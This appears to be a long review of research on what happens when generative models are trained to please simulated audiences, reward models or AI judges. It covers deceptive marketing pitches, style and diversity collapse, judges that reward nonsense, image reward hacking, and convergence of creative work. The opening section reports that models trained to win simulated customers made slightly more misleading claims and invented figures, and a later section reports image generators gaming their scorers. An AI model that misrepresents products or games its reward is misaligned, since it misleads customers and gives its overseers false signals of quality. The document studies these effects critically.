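Calibration requires two assumptions. The simulated response must capture everything about a change that affects real people, and its relation to real responses must be the same in the new test as in the old ones. The second assumption is especially doubtful for text written to please simulated consumers, because a calibration based on ordinary advertisements may not hold for advertisements selected for their favourable simulated responses.

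### Deception in text that wins simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what language models write after training to win over a simulated audience. Two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about eight billion parameters, wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions. They were told to be persuasive but stay true to the description. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, using biographies from a collection that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer chose between two pitches for the same product.

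One training method taught the model to write more like the winning pitches. Another also taught it to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check 1,024 new pitches for misrepresentation, and repeated the whole experiment with customers described only by traits such as age and income:

| Customers | Model | Training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches, before → after |
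| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | Llama | Winners only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama | Winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Winners only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Winners and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Demographic traits | Llama | Winners only | 58.8% | 2.44% → 2.70% |
| Demographic traits | Llama | Winners and comments | 57.1% | 2.44% → 3.58% |
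| Demographic traits | Qwen | Winners only | 54.0% | 1.17% → 1.27% |
| Demographic traits | Qwen | Winners and comments | 57.8% | 1.17% → 1.23% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" are choices by simulated customers. The 14.0% is the relative rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times, its results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a larger difference than training produced.

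Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, which suggests a small real effect. But it didn't rise most where the models' pitches gained most with the customers. Qwen's pitches became more misleading when they had gained almost nothing, and hardly changed when they had gained nearly eight points. Training a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches would show whether the cause is competition or just further training.

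Some effects outside advertising were larger. When Qwen wrote social media posts and learned from both winners and comments, the share of posts with figures that weren't in the source article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou call this disinformation. Under the same training, Llama won more contests, but its share of such posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. With the demographic audience, invented figures in election speeches didn't increase on average.

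The persuasive gain carried over to people. In 925 choices by 38 participants between pitches for 49 products, people preferred those from the trained Llama model 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the simulated rate. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24, so the result is less certain than it looks. Participants also judged only the text. In El and Zou's example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A customer can't check that claim until the case arrives, so neither simulated nor real choices between pitches would discourage it.

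### Whether different advertisers' work grows alike

None of these field tests compares the advertisements of different advertisers. Jiang and colleagues mention the diversity of Facebook's advertisements as a subject for future work. Chen and colleagues measure diversity, but only among alternative titles for one product. A developer who rewards that kind of variety could still end up with a thousand shops using the same five styles. For the same reason, advertisers created more variations with AdLlama, but that doesn't show that they became more different from one another.

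Advertisements may become somewhat more alike because many advertisers share the same systems. One scorer shaped the text that AdLlama generated for about 17,000 advertisers in the test. JD.com's system uses one list of 28 attributes to edit images in 44 product categories, and Taobao's model drew on a shared collection of successful titles.

Other features of these systems make convergence less likely. Each advertisement has to describe its own product, and a scorer trained on one advertiser's tests, like the one behind the 50 emails, may give high scores to different writing from one trained on another's. Human-written advertisements weren't necessarily varied to begin with. Chen and colleagues describe Taobao's human-written titles as often stuffed with keywords and their system's as more varied in style, though they support this with selected examples.

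Convergence could also make a scorer out of date. Suppose advertisements that opened with a question did better in past tests because few others did so. If every advertiser then opens with a question to get a high score, the technique loses its advantage, but the scorer will keep scoring it highly until someone retrains it on newer tests.

Meta could measure part of the effect with data it already has. Jiang and colleagues assigned advertisers to the two models at random and recorded each one's industry. Researchers could calculate how similar the texts are for pairs of advertisers in the same industry, then compare the average for pairs using AdLlama with that for pairs using the imitation model. A higher average for AdLlama would mean that training on clicks had made advertisers' texts more alike. To learn whether AI writing itself has this effect, they would also need a group of advertisers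 without the tool.

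## What happens when a generative model is trained to please an automated judge of stories or images?

Facebook's AdLlama learned to write advertisements from a scorer that predicted clicks. Stories and pictures rarely come with useful click records, so developers training models to produce them tend to use a reward model built from people's preferences, or a language model as the judge. The generative model produces several outputs for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and training then makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

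With no other constraint, the model would get its highest average score by answering each prompt with the single top-scoring output every time. Developers therefore often subtract the same penalty that AdLlama had for moving away from the original model. Without AdLlama's extra penalty for length, training maximises

average score − b × (KL divergence from the original model)

where b is the strength of the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single output to the goal of maximising an average score. The penalty opposes that pressure without removing it, and how well it does so depends on b.

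### How a small preference can remove a style

The trade-off has an exact solution. At the optimum, the probability of each output is proportional to

original probability × exp(score / b)

The exponential comes from the way the penalty grows. Moving a little probability from one style to a higher-scoring one raises the average score in proportion to the gap between their scores. It also raises the penalty, in proportion to b times the shift so far in the logarithm of their odds. At the optimum these two increases are equal, so the logarithm of the odds has shifted by the score gap divided by b.

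Suppose a model writes half its stories in a plain style and half in a lyrical one, and the scorer rates the lyrical stories 1 point higher. With b = 1, the odds of a lyrical story become 2.7 to 1, a split of about 73/27, and the effective number of styles falls from 2.0 to 1.79. With b = 0.1, the odds become exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, and the effective number of styles falls to almost exactly 1.

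If the scorer follows the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, a lead of 1 means that raters choose the lyrical story in 73% of comparisons. With b = 1, the model's output therefore has the same split as the raters' choices. A weaker penalty exaggerates the majority preference:

| Comparisons in which raters prefer the lyrical story | Lyrical share of output, b = 1 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 |
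| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 73% | 73% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The scorer is right in every row. In the top row, raters are almost evenly divided, yet with b = 0.01 the model produces a plain story only about once in 3,000. So diversity can collapse while the score stays accurate and average quality, as judged by the raters, rises slightly. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) treat the loss of variety as the natural result of training that reaches its optimum, whatever the algorithm.

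No value of b is safe for every scorer, because only the ratio of score gaps to b matters. Multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing b by ten.

The formula also implies that styles with equal scores keep their original odds. If a style makes up 1% of the original output and scores the same as the other 99%, it stays at 1% however weak the penalty is. With b = 0.1, it would have to score 0.46 higher to become equally common. Equal scores are common with language-model judges. The judge that Tutone and colleagues tested gave every AI-written story the maximum score, and *CreativeGame* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-class models tend to give 7 out of 10 whatever the input. Training against a judge like that wouldn't narrow a model's output much, but it couldn't make a good style more common if the original model rarely used it.

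Real training stops somewhere short of the optimum, and the route there depends on the method. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, worked out what three common methods do to solutions that are equally correct when the reward is a single number for correctness:

- STaR trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions. Whichever solution starts out more common gains on the others, and gains faster as its lead grows, until it is practically the only one left.
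- GRPO scores each solution relative to others for the same problem. Correct solutions keep their proportions on average, but each batch of training examples shifts them a little by luck and nothing pulls them back, so a solution can disappear by chance.
- DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, pulls correct solutions towards equal shares.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also count the last of these as a loss of diversity, even though equal shares give the highest effective number of solutions, because many solutions are rewordings of one another. If one approach has 90 possible wordings and another has ten, equal shares for every wording give the first approach 90% of the output. The theory concerns reasoning problems with right answers, so it applies to stories only where a judge can't tell them apart.

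### Raters who favour familiar text

A reward model takes its preferences from people, and people seem to like text that is easy to predict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and describe a rater's score as

score = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under the original model) + noise

If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for predictable text. To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and measured how predictable each answer was to two large language models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each give or take 0.07.

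Taken at face value, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that this bias is mild. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, paired stories differed in predictability by 0.3 to 0.45 on average, measured as log probability per token (a token is a word or part of one). With an α of 0.57, a text that is 0.4 more predictable would beat an equally correct rival about 56% of the time. But training with b = 0.1 would turn a 50/50 split between two such kinds of text into about 91/9 in favour of the more predictable kind.

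*Verbalized Sampling* also derives a general result. Among outputs of equal true quality, training raises the original probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α/b

and then rescales them to add up to 1. If γ is 5, for example, a 60/40 split becomes 88/12. The derivation uses the log probability of the whole text, however, while the estimates of α come from log probability per token. Putting 0.57 straight into this formula would therefore greatly overstate the effect on a long story.

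The HelpSteer pairs had equal ratings for correctness, but they may have differed in other ways. Predictable answers may be clearer, in which case the raters were partly rewarding quality. A justified preference narrows the output just as much as a bias does, but anyone who wants to correct the ratings needs to know which one they are dealing with. The raters were also judging answers, and they might be more tolerant of an unusual sentence in a story.

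### Where variety disappears during training

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers without being scored. Preference training comes next, often with DPO. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. If raters' taste for the familiar were the main cause of narrowing, most of the narrowing should happen during preference training.

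Olmo, a family of open models, is useful for testing this because its developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the openings of human-written stories and compared the continuations with the real ones. They cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and sampled five continuations each time. The largest of their three collections was 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019, for which they found:

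| Who wrote the continuation | Unevenness of topic shifts | Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | Distance from human style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 | – |
| Raw model | 0.096 | 6.03 | 0.25 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| After preference training | 0.081 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The first measure is high when a story dwells on something for several sentences and then jumps to something else, and low when it moves on in even steps. The style measures use embeddings designed to ignore content. The raw model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, and training reduced that variation to below the human level.

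Emotions showed a similar pattern. A classifier labelled about 20% of sentences in the human continuations as conflict, compared with 47% for the raw model and 7.5% for the finished one. The share labelled neutral was 29% for the human authors, 13% for the raw model and 45% for the finished one.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to account for more than nine-tenths of the drop in style variation. But at that step the researchers also switched from prompting the model with a bare story opening to giving it an instruction in chat format, which may explain some of the drop. When Li and colleagues compared the five continuations of the same opening, variation fell to 83% of the raw model's level after supervised fine-tuning and to around 40% after preference training. By this measure, preference training caused more of the drop. This measure is also closer to the formula, which describes the spread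 of outputs for one prompt.

The finished model also wrote in much the same style whatever story it was continuing. The human collections, which also included workshop stories and stories from a self-publishing site, were up to 0.61 apart in style, while the finished model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. *New Yorker* fiction changed most because it started furthest from the model's usual style.

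Li and colleagues did not have readers rate the continuations, and they make no claim about which were better. Some readers may prefer stories with less conflict and steadier pacing, and raters with that preference could have contributed to the change.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did measure quality, though with an automated judge. They followed smaller Olmo models along three training routes and sampled 16 outputs for each prompt. The table shows how much of the raw model's diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks:

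| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning model | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| General assistant | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

On story prompts, the raw model's 16 outputs amounted to 6.9 effectively different stories, while the finished reasoning model and the finished assistant each produced about 2.6. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred these less varied stories to the raw model's more than 97% of the time.

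That win rate probably overstates the trained models' advantage. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which suits the trained versions, while the raw model's developers recommend 1.0. The raw model's stories scored only 0.23 for variety of wording, compared with 0.80 for the reasoning model's, which suggests that many of them were repetitive. A judge would easily prefer a competent but formulaic story to a repetitive one.

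The reasoning model lost most of its variety before anyone applied a preference or a reward, so raters' familiarity bias can't be the whole explanation. Karouzos and colleagues point to its training examples, which came from only two other AI models. The assistant started from the reasoning model's fine-tuned version, then learned from a wider range of examples and recovered 40% of the lost diversity on a typical task. That bias might still have contributed indirectly, through the training of the AI models that wrote the examples.

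Training a model to imitate people can make its output more diverse. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on people's survey answers and on human-written programs. With enough examples, the models' diversity moved towards the human level, whether it had started too low or too high. For the same reason, a model's output will become narrow if the examples it imitates are narrow.

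The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept almost all their variety on story prompts, and the judge preferred their stories to the raw model's only about half the time. Their rewards had little to do with fiction, so training had no score gap between kinds of story to amplify. This fits the formula. Neither Olmo study trained a model specifically to please a judge of stories, so both show only what ordinary assistant training does to fiction. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that model-written stories resemble one another more than human ones do even without such training.

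### Elias and the lighthouse

A small part of the training data may strongly influence which details recur in a model's stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts, and found that 88.3% contained words from a list of 11. The list includes the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. The models differed little.

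These words are uncommon in published fiction and in the text that models first learn from, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data that all four models' developers probably used. They traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its later training data, as *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports. Lighthouse stories are rare even in that data, where the typical story is more likely to feature copyrighted characters or adult content.

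An exponential formula could explain how a rare pattern came to dominate. If lighthouse stories made up 1% of a model's stories and scored 1 point higher than the rest, training with b = 0.1 would raise their share to more than 99%. Alternatively, developers may train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave the lighthouse stories as the main examples of acceptable fiction. Both explanations are consistent with finding the words in the data. Retraining the open model without the 3,053 stories would show whether the pattern would appear without them.

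### Judges that reward literary-sounding nonsense

In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich published an experiment on how the model judges prose. GPT-5's own stories sounded literary but often made little sense, which Heilig attributed to OpenAI optimising the model to write text that other language models would rate highly. Anyone with access to the models can test how they rate such text, but his claim about how OpenAI trained GPT-5 is a conjecture.

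*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes Heilig's later tests of how newer models judge writing. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. Heilig then made increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, consistently rated nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. One phrase that scored well began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

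Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's assessment of it. After the first experiment, Heilig noticed the label "literary experiment" in GPT's responses to some of the test phrases, and suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. The model could also have picked up the phrases from web pages about the experiment. Either way, a model that recognises old test phrases may still misjudge new ones, so each new test needs new phrases.

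Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved, told AFP that people might not be very different from the models. Readers sometimes admire prose they can't follow. Giving the same texts to human readers, without telling them which were nonsense, would show how much of the effect is specific to the models.

The conjecture about training is much harder to support. Heilig's tests show that a person or a model could score higher with these judges by writing nonsense. They don't show that OpenAI used such a judge as a reward, or that doing so produced the style of GPT-5's stories. The style of the stories and the judges' preferences could both come from the same training data, even if GPT-5 was never trained against a judge. A direct test would train one copy of a model against a language-model judge and another against human ratings, then have readers who don't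 know which is which mark every sentence that makes no sense.

Familiarity bias can't explain the result, because Heilig's nonsense is about as unpredictable as grammatical text gets. A reward model trained on people's ratings may push a generative model towards expected words, while a language model asked to judge literary quality may push it towards bizarre ones.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* examined whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the same model prefer predictable stories when it acts as a judge. In the Zephyr model family, the trained versions' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising per token than the raw model's, as measured by an unrelated model. For OLMo-2 the drop was 7% to 9%. But when comparing two stories, the trained judges barely favoured the predictable one more than the raw models had. The data are consistent with an increase of at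 most about 5 percentage points in how often they chose it, even for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

Training made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. It also led to the failures on scrambled text described earlier, which occurred when the judges were asked which story was "more creative". One Zephyr judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time, although every judge chose the intact story when asked which was "better". These models have only seven billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for GPT-5.4, but both experiments suggest that asking a judge to assess creativity or literary quality can lead it to reward text that makes no sense.

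Evidence also suggests that a judge can rate writing without relying much on fancy vocabulary. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took passages by five famous authors, weakened one feature at a time, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rate each version out of 10. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the rating by 0.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 for simplifying the structure and 2.3 for making the voice generic.

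That doesn't contradict Heilig, because taking rare words out of good prose is a different test from putting them into empty prose. A judge's scores might change little in the first test and still rise sharply in the second. The fame of the texts also complicates the result. In a related test by Moëll, DeepSeek R1 named the author or work in its reasoning for six of 30 texts, including four of the five literary ones. Those four averaged 9.5, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. If the judge also recognised the weakened passages, it may have scored them lower for departing from the originals.

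The choice of judge also matters. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to rate AI-written literary texts above human ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed better with human raters. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian texts, different models came closest to the human ratings on originality, creativity and fluency. Training against a judge with GPT-4o's tendency would reward a model for sounding more like an AI, whether or not readers enjoyed it.

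### What image scorers reward

Developers train image generators with roughly two kinds of scorer. One kind estimates how attractive a picture is. The LAION aesthetic score does this using image features from CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, while HPS, PickScore and ImageReward are trained on people's choices or ratings of generated pictures. The other kind checks whether the picture matches the prompt, for instance by using an object detector to look for a requested tennis racket.

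*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as what happens when training raises an image's score but people think the image is worse. The problem remains common. In August 2026, *PAST*, a paper on making image generators more efficient, still described it as unresolved and listed distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns among the symptoms.

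Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of the image generator Janus-Pro against different scorers while tracking several other measures. Training against HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, which became over-saturated and unrealistic as training went on. After about 1,200 steps, the measures began to collapse. Training against the object detector produced simple scenes with the requested object in the middle, which is an efficient way to score well with a detector, but the pictures became less varied and less realistic.

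Every scorer they tried also led to broken objects, such as bent rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one intact picture and one with visible faults, and checked which picture the existing scorers rated higher. Ties count as half:

| Scorer | What it estimates | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
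| ImageReward | People's preferences | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | Overall quality and match with the prompt | 65% |
| Object detector | Whether the requested objects are present | 58% |
| ORM | Whether the image matches the prompt | 56% |
| HPS | People's preferences | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 42% |

The object detector and ORM gave equal scores to about 70% of the pairs, so a distorted racket usually did not lower the score. The aesthetic scorer preferred the faulty picture more often than chance would explain. Like the scorer in the example of emotive words, these scorers can judge ordinary work well and still fail to stop a generator from producing extra limbs.

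A very small scoring error can make a model strongly favour a faulty picture. For one prompt, about shoes and a chair, HPS gave the intact picture 0.3293 and the faulty one 0.3362. With b = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a weak penalty, the formula converts that gap of 0.0069 into odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the faulty picture.

But training against HPS didn't make the pictures worse overall. On WISE, a separate benchmark, ratings rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism, from 0.24 to 0.30 for matching the prompt, and from 0.38 to 0.61 for visual appeal. Those figures presumably come from a version saved before the collapse. Visual appeal, the quality closest to what HPS scores, improved most, as one would expect if the score rose faster than overall quality. However, Hong and colleagues report that training against HPS lowered the scores from ORM and the object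 detector, both of which check the picture against the prompt. A developer who used only one of these measures could conclude that training had helped or that it had done harm, depending on the measure.

Hong and colleagues judged the loss of variety by looking at the pictures and didn't measure it. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), which trained image generators against the LAION aesthetic score, separates the outcomes more carefully. It uses two other scorers to check whether the pictures still match their prompts and appeal to people. It measures diversity by how different the pictures look from one another, both within each prompt and across all the samples.

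A generator's diversity score within a prompt can differ from its score across prompts. If it gave every prompt its own fixed composition, for example, its images would vary little within a prompt but a lot across prompts. Distorted images complicate the measurement, because two pictures with different broken limbs may count as more different than two well-made ones. A diversity score is therefore hard to interpret unless somebody has also checked the images for faults.

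## Does creative work converge even when nobody optimises a score?

Creative work can converge without a score because creators copy one another, follow fashions or start using the same AI tool. Even rival tools may produce similar work because they learned from similar data. So if a platform starts scoring videos and they look more alike a year later, that is only weak evidence that the score caused the change.

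### Images that drift without a scorer

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) tested a process that used neither people nor scores. One AI model drew an image from a text prompt, another described the image, and the first then drew a new image from that description. In 700 runs of 100 rounds each, with varied starting prompts, the images converged on 12 dominant motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. The images also converged when other pairs of models were used.

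In a chain this long, a small bias is enough to cause convergence. If an unusual detail has a 5% chance of disappearing in each round, it has a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 rounds. No score guided these loops, though the image generator's developers may have used one earlier, for example to choose attractive pictures for its training data.

People produce similar drift when they pass things on. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, cite experiments in which languages, writing systems and songs became simpler and more regular as one person after another learned them. They looked for the same pattern on Artbreeder, a website where people make images by mixing existing pictures and text prompts with AI. Its daily "remix parties" each start from a single image. Users remix any image in the party, enter the results and like one another's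 entries.

The data cover 130,882 images from 368 parties between April 2024 and May 2025. Youngblood and colleagues trained a model on half of the parties to estimate how common each kind of image was, and used it to measure novelty in the other half. They measured complexity by the number of separate segments in an image. The table converts their estimates into percentages, for an image one standard deviation above average on each property:

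| Property of the image | Change in likes | Change in later remixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | +4.1% | −1.2% |
| Complexity | +0.2% (could be chance) | −6.8% |
| Difference from the images it was made from | −1.1% | +4.1% |

Users liked novel images slightly more but remixed them slightly less. Although likes were the visible reward, images became less novel over the course of a party and, according to Youngblood and colleagues, converged on familiar themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

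That reward was very weak, however. If a typical image gets ten likes, one that is a standard deviation more novel gets about 0.4 more, which no user would notice. The result shows that likes didn't prevent the drift, but it doesn't show that users knowingly gave up likes. Some users may also have chosen familiar themes because they expected them to be popular.

The drift is small and less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Novelty fell by 0.01 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in time. It didn't clearly fall with depth (the number of remixes between an image and the original), and complexity rose slightly with depth. These estimates hold the parent images constant, so they exclude any drift that images inherit from their parents, and the total could be larger. "Closer together" refers to the distance between an image and its parents, not between all the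 images in a party. The evidence for convergence on particular themes comes from visually inspecting a map of the images.

Youngblood and colleagues say they can't use their data to separate users' preferences from the platform's customs and the image generators' biases. Users were also instructed to keep some aspect of the original. The study is still useful evidence that familiar material can spread without an automated score, because people choose what is easy to build on.

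### Writers who share an AI tool

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested whether story ideas from GPT-4 make writers' work more alike. Each of 293 writers wrote an eight-sentence story on a randomly assigned topic. A third had no AI help, a third could request one three-sentence idea, and the rest could request up to five. None of the writers saw a score or earned a bonus for good work.

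Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and ratings of usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness included suitability for the audience and for publication. Writers who scored lower on a word test of creativity gained most. But although the writers had no score to optimise, their stories also became more similar to the average story in their group, by 0.9 points out of 100 with one idea and 0.7 with five. Among writers without AI, this measure ranged over only 8.1 points.

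But GPT-4 had already been through preference training, so a scorer may have narrowed its ideas before any writer saw them. An earlier experiment, reported in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), offers a way to check this. In it, 38 writers wrote 300 short essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the raw language model GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays it helped with.

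| How people wrote | Mean similarity between essays on a topic |
| --- | --- |
| Alone | 0.1536 |
| With GPT-3 | 0.1578 |
| With InstructGPT | 0.1660 |

The experiment measured similarity as the overlap in wording between summaries of each essay's main points. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant, and it came mainly from the model's text, as what people wrote themselves did not become more alike. The contrast with the raw GPT-3 model suggests that training on human feedback contributes to convergence, but InstructGPT was also trained on examples of following instructions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The estimated increase with GPT-3 was also a third of that with InstructGPT, so GPT-3 may have had a small effect that 100 essays per group were too few to detect.

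AI ideas don't always make people's work more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people examples of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre, then asked them for their own. The comparison group saw only recent answers from its own earlier participants, while other groups also saw a few or many ideas from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas made a group's answers more varied, and the variety grew faster over time, but the originality of individual answers didn't change.

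Different comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement with Doshi and Hauser. Their writers without AI worked from their own ideas, so a shared source could only make their work more alike. The people in Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparison group could already see one another's answers, and AI ideas gave them something else to draw on. An AI tool may therefore make isolated writers more alike but add variety in a community where people already draw on one another's ideas.

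The effect can also differ between features of the same text. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise 1,375 student essays on two topics, using three prompts. After revision, the essays differed much less in how well they held together, with variance falling by 70% to 78%, but differed more in how many perspectives they included. Differences in depth of argument shrank or grew depending on the prompt. Another language model rated these features. If its scale had a maximum, some of the variance could have been lost because most revised essays scored near the top.

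### Different models, similar answers

AI working alone can produce even more uniform work than people using AI. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, studied 331 people who used GPT-4o to write marketing campaigns for a fictional company selling lab-grown meat. They also had AI write 100 campaigns alone. A language-model judge scored all 100 at 8 out of 10, but they were much closer to the average campaign than the ones people had helped to write. On a measure of distance from that average, the AI-only campaigns scored 31.8, compared with 53.7 for campaigns by people using the ordinary assistant.

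Nobody had optimised the 100 campaigns against the judge, so its score didn't make them alike. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Every person in the study used AI, so there is no figure for people working without it, and participants could earn a small bonus for campaigns that ranked highly for quality and creativity. If the average included the AI's own campaigns, those campaigns would also have moved the average closer to them.

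Language models tend to repeat themselves, and different models also tend to give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the mean similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

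The study compares these figures with the similarity between answers to randomly chosen requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. The gap looks extreme, but answers about different subjects, such as time and phone cases, would differ whoever wrote them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, calculated a more suitable baseline from many of the same answers. They compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so answers from the least similar models in the original study were about as similar as answers that express different ideas on the same subject.

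Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of all same-request pairs did, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled what each metaphor compared time to. It was a river in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and in 81% of 750 answers from 15 newer ones. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so other topics would probably give less extreme results.

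Neither study shows whether human answers would vary more. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a hundred people might choose that comparison nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them. If models learned a common human preference for rivers, their answers would converge without any scorer, though a scorer could still strengthen that preference.

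### Similarity before preference training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models acquire most of this similarity from the text they first learn from, and that later training brings it out. They gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to two families of open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The table shows the mean similarity between one model's answers to a request:

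| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.041 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.025 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.807 | 0.101 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.815 | 0.083 |

Most of the increase in similarity came with preference training. Fortier and colleagues emphasise how similar the answers already were before it, but that similarity was close to the baseline from Schaeffer and colleagues, which uses the same embedding model and half of the same requests. If different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.71, the smaller Tülu model showed no excess similarity after supervised fine-tuning, and the larger one showed very little.

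By that estimate, later training accounts for about four-fifths or more of the excess in the Tülu models, but only a fifth to a third in the Olmo models. These shares are rough because the baseline comes from other models' answers and varies between requests. They fit the earlier studies, in which the training stage that removed the most variety depended on the model and its training examples.

Fortier and colleagues also tested raw models. The models gave varied completions of "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", but the answers converged when the prompt began with a chatbot-style "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 then compared time to a river in 87% of cases, Olmo 3 to a thief in 85%, and Qwen3 to a thief in 76%.

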